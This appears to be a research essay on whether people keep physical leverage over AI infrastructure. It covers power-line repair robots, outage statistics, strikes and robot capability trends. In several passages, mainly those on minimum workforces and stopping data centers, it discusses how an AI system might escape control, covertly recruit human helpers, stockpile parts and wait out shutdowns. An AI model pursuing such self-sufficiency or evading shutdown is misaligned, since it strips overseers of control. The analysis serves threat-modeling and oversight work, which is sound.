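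The share could rise quickly. State Grid's purchasing plan includes about 3,500 robots besides the dogs. If all of them were line robots and each did one job per working day, they could do more than half of the estimated 1.5 million jobs. But some will have other uses, and many local companies are only starting to use line robots. Tianshui's power company used its first live-line robot in January 2026, under remote control (China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026)). Gannan's followed in April, at an altitude of about 3,000 meters (CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026)).

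Even if robots did half of all live-line jobs, people might be present at every one. The French grid company Enedis has been developing robotic live-line work since 2018 and its current prototype, TST-Bot, since 2022 (E.DSO, *TST-Bot*, 2025). Two qualified lineworkers each control one of the robot's arms, using views from four cameras, while a supervisor follows the work on a third screen (Hirtz, 2025). If an ordinary crew for the same job also has two lineworkers and a supervisor, the robot saves no labor, although it keeps people away from live wires.

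Japanese power companies were already using operator-controlled robots for live-line work in the 1990s, so teleoperation can last for decades without being replaced by autonomy. *Sky-Worker* (2024) gives one reason, which is that fully autonomous robots were uncontrollable on power lines. Purely remote-controlled robots often failed too, so the Sky-Worker robot shifts control between the person and the machine during the job. *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) describes a similar robot that also detects and reduces sudden movements by the operator. It successfully connected wires to a live line in the field.

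YIJIAHE's newest robot, developed with Huawei Cloud, needs less steering. It finds the connection points and plans its own movements, and in tests it finished jobs in under 30 minutes. One person might eventually supervise several such robots, which would reduce the human work in each repair but wouldn't yet make the repair autonomous.

### What outage statistics leave out

In its simplest form, the indicator is the share of physical repairs that machines finish with no person on site:

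$$A = \frac{\text{repairs finished with nobody on site}}{\text{all physical repairs}}$$

Inspection and switching don't count, and neither does installing new equipment. Power companies don't publish this figure, but many publish two statistics about outages. SAIDI, the system average interruption duration index, is the average time that a customer goes without power in a year. SAIFI, the frequency index, is the average number of interruptions per customer. Dividing one by the other gives CAIDI, the average length of an interruption:

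$$\text{CAIDI} = \frac{\text{SAIDI}}{\text{SAIFI}}$$

The example of the fallen line shows how little these statistics reveal about who does the repairs. The figures in the table are calculated as if the line's 2,000 customers were the whole system and, as is common, exclude interruptions of less than five minutes. The last column is for a hypothetical slow robot that repairs the line in ten hours with nobody there.

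| | Crew repair, no automatic switching | Crew repair, automatic switching | Robot repair, automatic switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIDI | 5 hours | 1.25 hours | 2.5 hours |
| SAIFI | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CAIDI | 5 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Crew dispatches | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Repairs with nobody on site | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Automatic switching cuts SAIDI by three-quarters, but a crew still has to make the repair. The robot worsens both SAIDI and CAIDI, although it is the only change in the table that reduces the need for people on site.

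Real figures are just as hard to interpret. The Shantou Power Supply Bureau (汕头供电局) in southern China reported an average of 1.94 hours without power and 0.60 interruptions per customer for 2025, which gives a CAIDI of about 3.2 hours. The same calculation gives two hours for the city's Jinping district. Even without robots, Jinping's figure could be lower because its crews worked faster or traveled shorter distances, or because it had fewer long outages for planned maintenance.

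Human work can also improve the reliability statistics. Hunan's average outage time fell by 43% between 2023 and 2025. The improvement came with automated fault diagnosis and better dispatching, but also with extensive live-line work, in which crews maintain a line without cutting off customers' power. State Grid Jiangsu Electric Power also mentions live-line maintenance in explaining its 51 years without a major blackout. Its customers lose power for an average of 0.35 hours a year, compared with about 5.6 hours implied by the reported reliability of 99.936% for State Grid as a whole.

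The number of times a company sends out a crew is a better guide, but automated inspection can distort it. Suppose 100 faults normally require 50 trips to find the damage and 100 to repair it. If drones replace the 50 search trips, total trips fall by a third, even though people still do every repair. Counting only the trips and working hours spent on repairs would avoid this distortion.

### Storm days

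A yearly average would hide the days when grids need people most. Suppose a power company makes ten repairs on an ordinary day and has crews for twenty. A storm then causes 2,400 breaks at once. With only its own crews, the company would need 240 days to clear the backlog while keeping up with ordinary repairs. If crews from elsewhere raised the total to 200 repairs a day, it would need about 13 days.

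If robots took over all the ordinary repairs but couldn't do storm work, they would make about 60% of the year's repairs. But the company's own crews would need 120 days to repair the storm damage, so the company would depend on outside crews nearly as much as before. After Hurricane Sandy struck the eastern United States in 2012, tens of thousands of workers came from across the US and Canada to help restore power.

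Today's live-line robots are poorly suited to storm repair. They are most useful when a line is intact and live and the crew knows exactly which part needs attention. After a storm, many lines are dead and lying on the ground, so using a robot spares workers less danger, and the job is messier. The robot also has to arrive by truck, and fallen trees may block the road. Drones can fly over the trees once the wind drops, but they can't carry a half-ton pole.

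One possible advantage of robots is that a large grid company could gather them from many regions, as it now does with crews, and have them work through the night. This would reduce the need for people only if the company also had machines to clear roads, drive the trucks and supply the robots with parts.

Many American power companies already separate storm days in their outage statistics. A standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association, has a company take the logarithm of its SAIDI for each day over five years and calculate the mean, *α*, and the standard deviation, *β*. A day counts as a "major event day" if its SAIDI is above

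$$T = e^{\alpha + 2.5\beta}$$

If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about two days a year will pass this threshold. Companies often leave these days out of their main reliability figures so that a bad storm doesn't hide how well they normally perform. These days matter too much to leave out of a measure of human physical leverage, but the same threshold could split the repairs into two groups, with a separate share for each. Companies should assign each repair to the day the damage happened, because crews may finish it weeks later.

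### Data centers with their own power

A data center that generates its own electricity needs the grid less, so lineworkers can lose leverage over AI even if robots don't repair any power lines. The AI company xAI, for example, installed gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis.

Suppose ten equally large data centers all rely on the grid, and machines do 2% of grid repairs without people. Six of the data centers then build enough generation to run without the grid. The indicator is still 2%, but losing the grid would now stop 40% of the ten data centers' computing instead of all of it.

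If the data centers used gas turbines, some of the lost leverage would move to the people who supply the gas and maintain the turbines. If a company also kept its grid connection as a backup, neither these people nor the lineworkers could stop the data center alone.

The robots in Heilongjiang, Zhenjiang and Beijing work on 10-kilovolt lines, which distribute power locally, but the largest data centers generally take their power from transmission lines at much higher voltages, through their own substations. If robots took over all repairs on 10-kilovolt lines, the indicator for a whole grid company could rise a lot while the equipment that supplies AI still depended on human crews.

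### Building before mending

Robots may be able to build energy infrastructure long before they can repair it. In Louisiana, ten 72-ton robots are driving steel piles for a solar project that will help power Hyperion, Meta's largest data center. They drive nearly 1,000 piles a day, which can be about 14 feet long and weigh 200 pounds, and do more than half of the pile-driving, according to *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026). Noah Ready-Campbell, chief executive of Built Robotics, which makes the robots, estimates that a conventional crew would need three to four times as many workers for the same output. People still fuel, supply and monitor the robots.

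Pile-driving suits robots because the job is nearly the same every time. They work in marked-off areas with no live wires overhead, and a plan specifies the position of every pile. A repair crew often doesn't know what it will find and has to work around whatever is still standing.

Some robots improve power lines that already work. FulcrumAir's robots install spacers, which keep parallel wires apart, and markers that help birds avoid the lines (Rocking Robots). In a pilot with Hydro-Québec, AssetCool used drones to apply a coating that lets transmission lines carry more power, according to a company announcement in Utility Dive (2026).

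Faster construction could increase the need for repair crews. If robots helped a company build three times as many lines with the same number of builders, and the new lines failed as often as the old ones, the company would have three times as many faults to repair. Repair crews would then be harder to replace when the AI stack was growing fastest.

Over a longer period, cheap construction could have the opposite effect. A company might leave a broken row of solar panels in place and build another, much as data centers leave failed servers in their racks. It might even build a new power line beside a damaged one. The share of repairs done by machines could then stay at zero while the need for repair crews disappeared. Machines would first have to install panels, wire them and connect new lines autonomously, and driving piles is only an early step.

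### The best form of the measure

The most useful version of this measure would cover only the lines and substations that supply AI data centers and the factories those data centers depend on. It would give the share of faults that machines permanently repaired without anyone on site or controlling them remotely, with separate figures for ordinary days and storms. It would list remote-controlled repairs separately.

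Power companies should also report the human hours per repair, including the time of drivers, supervisors and remote operators. These hours could start falling years before any repair became fully autonomous. A list of repairs that no machine has completed alone would show whether progress has gone beyond branches and insulators to broken conductors, poles and transformers. Data-center owners would need to report how much of their computing could continue without the grid, and for how long.

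Outage records and crew time sheets should already contain much of this information. Regulators that collect SAIDI could also ask how many people went to the site of each fault. They would need to define the site broadly enough to count a crew waiting in a truck around the corner.

The share of field repairs done fully autonomously is probably zero or nearly zero at every large grid company today. Replacing an ordinary insulator may be the best early test. The Zhenjiang robot could already find the wires and plan its movements, so the steps left to automate include driving to the pole, setting up the robot, loading the new insulator and dealing with anything that goes wrong. If a company routinely did all of this with nobody there, the share would begin to rise, though only for one of the easier repairs and only in good weather.

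## When being needed gives people power over AI

People still do almost all the physical repair of the grid, so AI depends on repair crews in the sense that computing would eventually stop if nobody did the work. This dependence gives the crews leverage only if they can refuse to work. A mine worked by prisoners depends on them completely, but they have little leverage if guards can force them to dig.

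People whose work AI needs have leverage only if they know that their work matters and can stop together. They must also be hard to replace, buy off or coerce, and the machines must fail before the strikers give in. Much of this comes down to timing. A walkout stops a facility only if

$$T_{\text{survive}} < T_{\text{replace}} \quad\text{and}\quad T_{\text{survive}} < T_{\text{hold}}$$

where $T_{\text{survive}}$ is the facility's survival time, $T_{\text{replace}}$ is how long the operator needs to find and train other workers, and $T_{\text{hold}}$ is how long the strikers can hold out. Counts of robots and unattended hours give some information about $T_{\text{survive}}$ but none about the other two.

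### Knowing which work matters

Some of the people AI depends on work far from any computer. In June 2026, a strike by South Korean drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete disrupted construction of Samsung and SK Hynix chip plants, as Chen reported in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (2026). Those drivers could see what they were helping to build, but someone who makes bearings for pumps may not know that some of the pumps cool AI chips.

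Workers can also be close to AI without having much leverage over it. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that guards at the California offices of several technology companies voted to authorize a strike. KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reports that the guards later went on strike, which drew attention to their role in protecting the companies. But AI models run in data centers, so they would keep running if an office had no guards. The guards also work for staffing agencies, which makes it easier for the AI companies to replace them.

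Cotra notes that an AI system might also get human help in secret. A contractor who thought the job was ordinary maintenance would have no reason to refuse it.

### Skilled work without skilled workers

Cotra and Lee discussed an arrangement in which unskilled people wear head cameras and take directions from an AI through earpieces. Even if this arrangement took tens of millions of people, as Lee expects, they wouldn't have to be today's technicians.

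*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes AI-directed human labor as a stage that would probably come before fully automated robot factories, because it requires better AI but not better robots. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them in real time, improve whole factories, and coordinate large projects.

Davidson and Hadshar very tentatively estimate that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive and organizations three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. Wages for physical work might rise, but each worker would be easier to replace with another. Physical work could therefore become more valuable to AI while each worker lost bargaining power.

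Some of Meta's data-center workers think the company is already moving in this direction. iPhone in Canada's *Meta is Looking to Replace Data Centre Workers with Robots* (2026) reports that Meta is developing AI tools to guide lower-skilled staff through complex tasks. Workers fear that Meta will hire fewer experienced troubleshooters and more "smart hands", entry-level staff who follow an AI's instructions when the robots get stuck. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026) quotes one worker as saying that Meta wants people "just capable enough to follow AI instructions and not mess anything up".

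Meta's spokesperson replied, "We need more workers, not fewer." TechRepublic reports that the company has started programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. Both accounts could be true, since a company can hire more people while requiring less skill from some of them. The workers' account is weak evidence by itself because they are anonymous, fear for their jobs, and offer no hiring figures.

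Employers were breaking up skilled work long before AI. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* recalls Taylorism, the practice of timing factory workers and dividing their jobs into simple motions that lower-paid workers could do. Repair is harder to divide up because the technician first has to diagnose the fault. If AI can do that, much of the remaining work is following instructions.

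Skill requirements can also fall without AI. An apprentice electrician in Columbus, Ohio, said in Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) that data-center sites there hire mostly apprentices and lower-tier temporary workers, with almost no fully qualified electricians to train them.

### Training time as an indicator

The table shows how AI guidance could end technicians' leverage at an invented data center without any change in its robots.

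| | Before AI guidance | After AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs done by robots | 1% | 1% |
| Survival time without technicians | 60 days | 60 days |
| Time to hire and train replacements | 180 days | 14 days |
| Result of a 90-day strike | Site fails after about 60 days | Site keeps running |

Researchers should therefore track training time as well as robots. A useful definition would be how long someone with no experience needs, using the best available AI guidance, to learn to do a task to the normal standard. The operator should report this for every critical task, because a single task that takes a year to learn could still give the people who do it leverage.

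Researchers could measure this by repeating trials with beginners, like the one that could test AI guidance in a fab, every year with new people. Job advertisements would be a rougher check. If Meta began asking for much less experience for the same technician jobs, that would support its workers' account.

Legal requirements complicate the measure. A beginner with an earpiece might be able to repair high-voltage equipment but not be legally allowed to. The operator should report both the training time needed in practice and the training time required by law, because a government could waive the legal requirement in an emergency.

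Even if new technicians could be trained in a day, humans would still have some leverage, but it would shift from the current technicians to everyone who could do their jobs. A strike would work only if nearly all of those people also refused to do the work. Many might refuse to take orders from an AI, but the AI would need only enough of them to fill the jobs.

### When a few helpers are enough

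Cotra worries that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could meet that need. The table shows what share of the world's roughly eight billion people would have to cooperate.

| People needed | Share of humanity |
|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 in 270 |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |

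These shares assume that anyone can do the work. If 1,000 jobs required a skill that only 5,000 people had, one in five of those people would have to cooperate. AI guidance could remove the need for such scarce skills, so a small minimum workforce is much more dangerous when workers can be trained quickly.

A small workforce can also have more leverage. A thousand specialists can agree on a strike more easily than 30 million workers can, and the work depends more on each of them. But this advantage lasts only while nobody else can do their jobs, and a group that small is easier to threaten or pay off.

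In Cotra's example, the few thousand people work alongside millions of robots, so the robot indicators would already be high. Leverage could end much earlier if an AI system needed to keep only a small part of the AI stack running for a limited time. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* (2026) gives a range of 15 to 300 workers for an AI data center. If 300 people ran one and another 100 ran a solar plant and batteries beside it, they might keep the site running for several years with a large store of spare parts.

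People might do all the repairs at this site, and it would always be staffed. It couldn't make new chips, so it wouldn't be self-sufficient, but it could outlast a strike by everyone else who builds or maintains AI infrastructure. The AI would need the cooperation of only 400 people, whether they were loyal, deceived, well paid or afraid.

Cotra suggests watching for this kind of preparation, because an AI system that tried to take over soon would have to take steps toward greater self-sufficiency. It would be reasonable to check for unexplained stockpiles of parts or unapproved payments to maintenance contractors.

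### What Samsung's workers won

Samsung's chip workers had unusually strong leverage in 2026. Their company and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, and AI companies wanted more than the two could supply. More than 40,000 people reportedly joined a walkout in April (Tom's Hardware, *Samsung narrowly avoids 18-day chip strike after last-minute wage deal*). Before an 18-day strike planned for May, South Korea's prime minister warned that it could cause up to 100 trillion won ($66 billion) in economic damage (Newsday, 2026).

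The threat of a strike was enough to win Samsung workers a bonus deal. Sobhan (2026), in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, reports that about 78,000 employees became eligible for bonuses of roughly $370,000 each. If they all receive that amount, the total will be nearly $29 billion, less than half of the damage the prime minister feared. Almost 74% of the union members who voted supported the deal.

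The workers used their leverage to get a larger share of the profits from AI, not to restrict AI. Samsung could agree because uninterrupted production was worth more to it than the money. A demand to stop making AI chips would be much harder to meet, and it would threaten the profits that fund the workers' bonuses. The case shows that indispensable workers can win large concessions from a company, but it is weak evidence that they would or could stop AI.

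The deal also divided the workers. It paid some chip employees up to 100 times as much as smartphone staff, and roughly 18,000 members left the largest union (Tech Times, *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses*, 2026). The union lost its majority status (Fan, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*, 2026), and by November workers were forming a sixth union (The Korea Herald, *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts*, 2026). Even if Samsung needed its workers as much as before, they had become less able to act together.

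The labor ministry has since made a repeat harder with guidance that bonuses tied to a fixed share of profits can't be the subject of a labor dispute, as Kwon (2026) reports in *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*. But the Samsung deal encouraged other workers. The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) describes unions demanding large bonuses and protection against job losses from AI.

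Dockworkers have used a strike to win protection from automation. In October 2024, tens of thousands of them closed ports on the US East and Gulf coasts for three days and won a large pay rise. The contract they approved the next year also restricted automation. Workers who won similar limits in chip factories or data centers could keep some of their leverage for longer.

AI companies can also win over workers before any dispute begins. American building unions have made agreements with Meta and OpenAI that fund apprenticeships and promise more union jobs. Data centers now provide 60% of the work for one electricians' union branch in Columbus. Don Slaiman, an official in the same union near Washington, D.C., argues that if unions refuse the work, it will move to states where unions are weaker (Labor Notes). Other unions oppose the projects because they fear that AI will replace their members.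 *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes the same division between unions whose members gain construction jobs now and unions whose members may lose their jobs later.

### Strikes in essential services

Power workers can have a much faster effect. On June 3, 2024, during a dispute over Nigeria's minimum wage, strikers drove the operators out of a control room at about 1:15 a.m., and the national grid was down by 2:19. Generation fell from about 2,806 megawatts at midnight to 28 megawatts at 6 a.m., according to News Central's *Labour Unions Shut Down Nigeria's National Grid* (2024). The strikers also shut at least six substations (DW) and blocked workers sent to restore power (ABC News' *Nigeria loses electricity and major airports close as unions seek higher wages*). These details come from the state transmission company, which was on the other side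 of the dispute.

The unions suspended the strike within two days. In July, the government more than doubled the minimum wage, though to far less than the unions had demanded. The strikers had stopped the grid partly by keeping replacements out.

American air traffic controllers could not do that in 1981. About 13,000 of them went on an illegal strike, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike kept many flights going while the government trained replacements. The government already had enough qualified people to run a reduced service, even though $T_{\text{replace}}$ looked high because controllers take a long time to train.

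Many countries restrict strikes by such workers. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, accepts that governments may prohibit strikes in essential services, which its *Digest of decisions and principles of the Freedom of Association Committee* defines as those whose interruption would endanger people's lives, safety or health. These include electricity, telephone services and air traffic control, but not ports, mining, construction or fuel supply. Other services can become essential if a strike lasts long enough to endanger people.

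Under these principles, a government could forbid lineworkers to strike but would normally have to let miners and concrete drivers do so. The digest doesn't list data centers or chip fabs. Its closest entry is probably computer services for collecting taxes, which it considers nonessential. It also says that economic damage alone doesn't make a service essential. But if hospitals and emergency services came to rely on AI, governments would have a stronger case for restricting strikes at data centers, and workers could lose the right to stop AI just as stopping it began to have a large effect.

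Workers who lose the right to strike are supposed to get fast, impartial arbitration in return. Arbitration can settle a pay dispute, but an arbitrator would probably have no authority to decide whether an AI system should keep running.

Restrictions can also weaken a strike without banning it. Samsung Biologics, which makes drugs for other companies, obtained a court ruling that raised the number of processes its workers had to keep running from three to nine (Kim, *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes*, 2026). About 400 workers began a three-week strike in November 2026, but the ruling kept the risk of major disruption fairly low. After more than six months of talks, the union and the company still had no deal (Nam, *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike*, 2026).

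Workers may also dispute how officials use these powers. The Italian union USB complained to the European Committee of Social Rights (2026) that Italy had no dedicated procedure for reviewing the substance of decisions to ban or limit strikes in essential services.

### Who gives in first

Strikes in essential services also hurt people outside the dispute (ILO text filed with the International Court of Justice, 2023). This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to restrain AI by letting the grid fail. When a power line breaks, homes lose power immediately, while a data center can switch to backup generators, so striking lineworkers would harm their neighbors, and perhaps their own families, before they stopped the AI.

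Power-line repair crews could limit a strike to the lines that serve data centers, but many of those lines and substations also supply homes and hospitals. A strike by data-center technicians would be better targeted because it would mainly affect computing. That advantage will shrink as more people depend on AI for medical care, work or transport, and the public might then blame the strikers and demand that they return.

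AI systems may also withstand an interruption better than people do. A trained model is a set of files, and turning off the computers doesn't erase them. If the storage survives, the model can run again when the power returns. People can't pause their need for food, water and heat, and strikers need income to pay for them. A shutdown could still seriously harm an AI system if people used the time to delete the files or take control of the hardware.

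Companies that run AI lose revenue, and may lose customers, every day that their computers are off, so technicians could win a pay dispute quickly. The same pressure might not work on an AI system that had escaped its company's control and could wait out a shutdown.

### Stopping a data center without a strike

The Nigerian strikers stopped working and also entered control rooms to shut equipment down, which explains why the grid failed in about an hour. If they had only stayed at home, supervisors might have kept it running. Shutting equipment down, like using an off switch, requires only access, so a technician may still be able to do it even if the company could replace them next week.

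This gives people some protection even if robots and AI guidance make every worker replaceable. Some AI data centers have as few as 15 people working at them, so a very small group might be enough to shut one down. But its owner could move the computing to another site, restrict access to the equipment, or bring in someone else to turn it back on. Stopping AI everywhere would require many such groups to act at about the same time.

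Governments can act on a larger scale. Five US states have suspended approvals for new data centers, another 14 are considering it, and about 700 cities and counties have passed bans or pauses. In November 2026, voters approved 45 of 46 ballot measures restricting the projects. A developer in Maryland offered $110 million for local schools and amenities, but politicians still put its plans on hold (Labor Notes). Voters and politicians had political power over these projects whether or not the data centers needed their labor.

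Most of these measures stop only new data centers. A government could order a working site to close, but to enforce the order, its officials would have to be able to enter the site or disconnect it from outside, and then keep the power off.

A government might also use its power to keep AI running. During the Samsung dispute, South Korean officials threatened to use rarely invoked emergency powers to force a settlement because they feared for chip supplies and the national economy (Newsday). A country that relied on AI for its income or defense would have even more reason to intervene against people trying to stop the AI.

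## Whether the indicators would give enough warning

Workers and governments can use their leverage only while they still have it, so an indicator has to change early enough for somebody to act. The case for watching the indicators depends on four premises:

1. Human physical leverage falls gradually.
2. The indicators register the fall.
3. People outside the companies can see the indicators.
4. The warning comes sooner than the time needed to respond.

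The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

### One software release, many robots

If robots mainly lack good software, as Cotra suggested in the conversation with Lee, human leverage could fall in sudden steps. A company can send new software to every connected robot within hours, and a skill learned on one body may work on another. Google DeepMind (2025) found that the humanoid Apollo and a pair of Franka arms could do tasks it had taught only to ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot, much as they already use digital tools.

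Events in autumn 2026 came close to testing this idea. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that it promoted partly for its skill at using computers. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five attempts, the results were very good. Astra also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a test of robot control, ahead of models built specifically for robots. *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (未尽研究, 2026) reports that Jim Fan, who directs robotics at Nvidia, said the team there put Astra into its existing software on release day and raised all its benchmark scores to about 99% overnight.

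*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, which offers evaluations of robot models, compares each new model with π0, the best in Playground's index in October 2024. For two years, the leading model's odds of outscoring π0 on the same benchmark doubled about every five months. Since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Most of the recent rise came from two general-purpose models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which raised the odds from about 20:1 to 104:1 in eight days. If an indicator of leverage rose in the same way, a yearly survey would not detect the rise until it was over.

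Odds of winning a comparison don't measure useful work, though. On one set of real robots, the top language model fully finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees. Playground calculates that if the pace since September holds for another year, the top model will finish nine in ten, with each taking three minutes and costing $12. At the older pace, it would finish about a quarter. Three months of data is too little to show which projection is better.

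Speed is a serious limit for now. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, and Haoxiang You, a robotics researcher at Yale, told Williams that it is "not very useful" yet. It is also far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot depends on a connection to a data center. This dependence is a particular problem for repair work, because a robot sent to fix a network link could lose contact with the model if that link is down.

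### What robot hands still can't do

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid that already exists in large numbers. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Across the ten tasks, each model had 100 scored attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

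Results varied widely by task, which the average doesn't show. Every model could walk the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Much data-center repair involves moving cables and hoses, which are flexible like laundry. The simulation also leaves out overheating, which soon affects a real G1.

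Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who cofounded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks such failures will last. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that today's humanoids won't become dexterous however much investors spend on training them. As Clara Collier summarized the argument for Cotra and Lee, human skill relies on a very rich sense of touch, and robots lack sensors that could record the data they would need to learn that skill. If Brooks is right, better software can't suddenly make today's robots dexterous, because companies would first have to invent and build new hands. He expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither today's humanoids nor people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that Brooks still called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

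One reply is that robots may not need touch as much as people do. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* interviews the roboticist who set the household challenges that Physical Intelligence's robots mostly passed. He had expected robots to need force sensing to put a key in a lock or spread peanut butter. The company's robots, which have no force sensors, did both by sight after people had shown them enough examples. Collier mentioned a similar reply, that robots could combine pressure sensors with infrared and other signals, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar because their cameras see less well than a human eye.

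These results weaken Brooks's argument without refuting it, because fine handwork remains a weak spot. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid running Google DeepMind's July 2026 model, with one type of hand, could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36%. Repair has the same asymmetry, since taking a machine apart is usually easier than putting it back together so that it works. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes another simulated test, in which four leading general-purpose models understood instructions and space better than specialized robot software but did worse at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

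Evidence from working factories is more encouraging for robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced the successor to that July model on November 10. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in the order the line needed. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 96% success rate. Apptronik's chief executive said performance had improved markedly after only a few weeks of extra training and had dropped little when the robot moved to the real lines.

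A 96% success rate means one failure in 25. If the robot handled one bracket a minute, somebody would have to step in more than twice an hour. 宋 (2026) notes in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the companies did not disclose how many trials they ran, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. Those facts would show how close this is to ordinary factory work.

### From capable robots to working robots

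Even robots that can do a job take time to become common. Lee's examples, Waymo and Starship, both had machines that worked well years before they were widespread. In the *Asterisk* conversation, he added that Waymo's software now works, but the company still needs years to build factories and win approval from regulators. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares robotics with the history of language models. GPT-3 showed what language models could do in 2020, but capable AI agents arrived only in 2025. Lee dates the equivalent breakthrough for robots to July 2023, when Google announced a model called RT-2. If robots needed the same five years, they would reach the stage AI agents reached in 2025 by 2028, and companies would still have to build and install them.

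Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a broader argument for gradual change. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Similarly, a power company that bought capable repair robots would have to satisfy its insurers and safety regulators before it could send the robots out alone.

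Kapoor and colleagues think the next step is to ask whether institutions could remove such bottlenecks, for example by testing drugs faster. The owners of AI infrastructure have strong reasons to ask the same question about their own operations. Cotra notes that the AI industry is neither heavily regulated nor consumer-facing, that its culture favors new technology, and that AI companies could take over slow suppliers. This describes data centers much better than the grid or a nuclear plant, where regulators and public safety matter a great deal. Leverage could therefore fall quickly in one layer of the AI stack while barely changing in another.

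The number of existing robots also limits how much human labor one software release can replace. If there were 50,000 humanoids in the world and a release let each do half a person's work, they would replace 25,000 people, less than 0.1% of the tens of millions Cotra thinks AI needs. But 25,000 people could also fully staff 250 data centers with 100 workers each. If one company owned all the robots and used them at its own data centers, its technicians could lose their leverage within months.

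Building enough robots for the whole stack would take much longer. Makers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026. If they ship 40,000 in the full year and double their output every year after, they will need just over eleven years to make 100 million, the low end of Lee's estimate of the number needed. That assumes no robot wears out. Production could grow faster once robots helped to build robots, but an observer counting them would still see the growth.

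Human physical leverage over AI infrastructure as a whole will probably fall over years, but it could drop suddenly in particular layers. To catch those drops, researchers could run each major new AI model on robots that companies already own and test it on a fixed list of critical repairs. The results would show how much work existing robots could take over, even before any company had used them for it.

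### Routes that bypass robots

AI might also become self-sufficient without replacing human workers with robots. In her January essay, Cotra suggests that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

None of the four indicators would register this. On the day such machines first worked, robots might do only 1% of data-center repairs, and people might still repair every power line. There would also be very little time to react afterward. If the machines doubled every three hours and had enough material and energy, one gram of them would become a ton in about 60 hours.

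Lee doubts that this route is quick, by analogy with flight. Airplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. He thinks living tissue may have similar advantages that engineers can't reproduce with steel and plastic, such as the ability to heal a cut. He expects that enough smart AI would eventually find a solution, but perhaps not for decades.

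The two forecasters disagree mainly about how fast very intelligent systems could discover radically new technology. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Designing a self-copying machine is also open-ended, and each experiment may take days or weeks. However, this evidence is about today's agents, and Cotra's route depends on much better ones.

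Observers could still watch for the early stages, because AI would need laboratories, chemicals and either people or robots to do the experiments until such machines can support themselves. New indicators, such as orders for synthetic DNA or the hours that automated biology labs run without scientists, might reveal unusual activity, but ordinary medical research would produce the same signals. The four measures can warn about the loss of leverage through automation of today's industry, but people who take the biological route seriously need other evidence.

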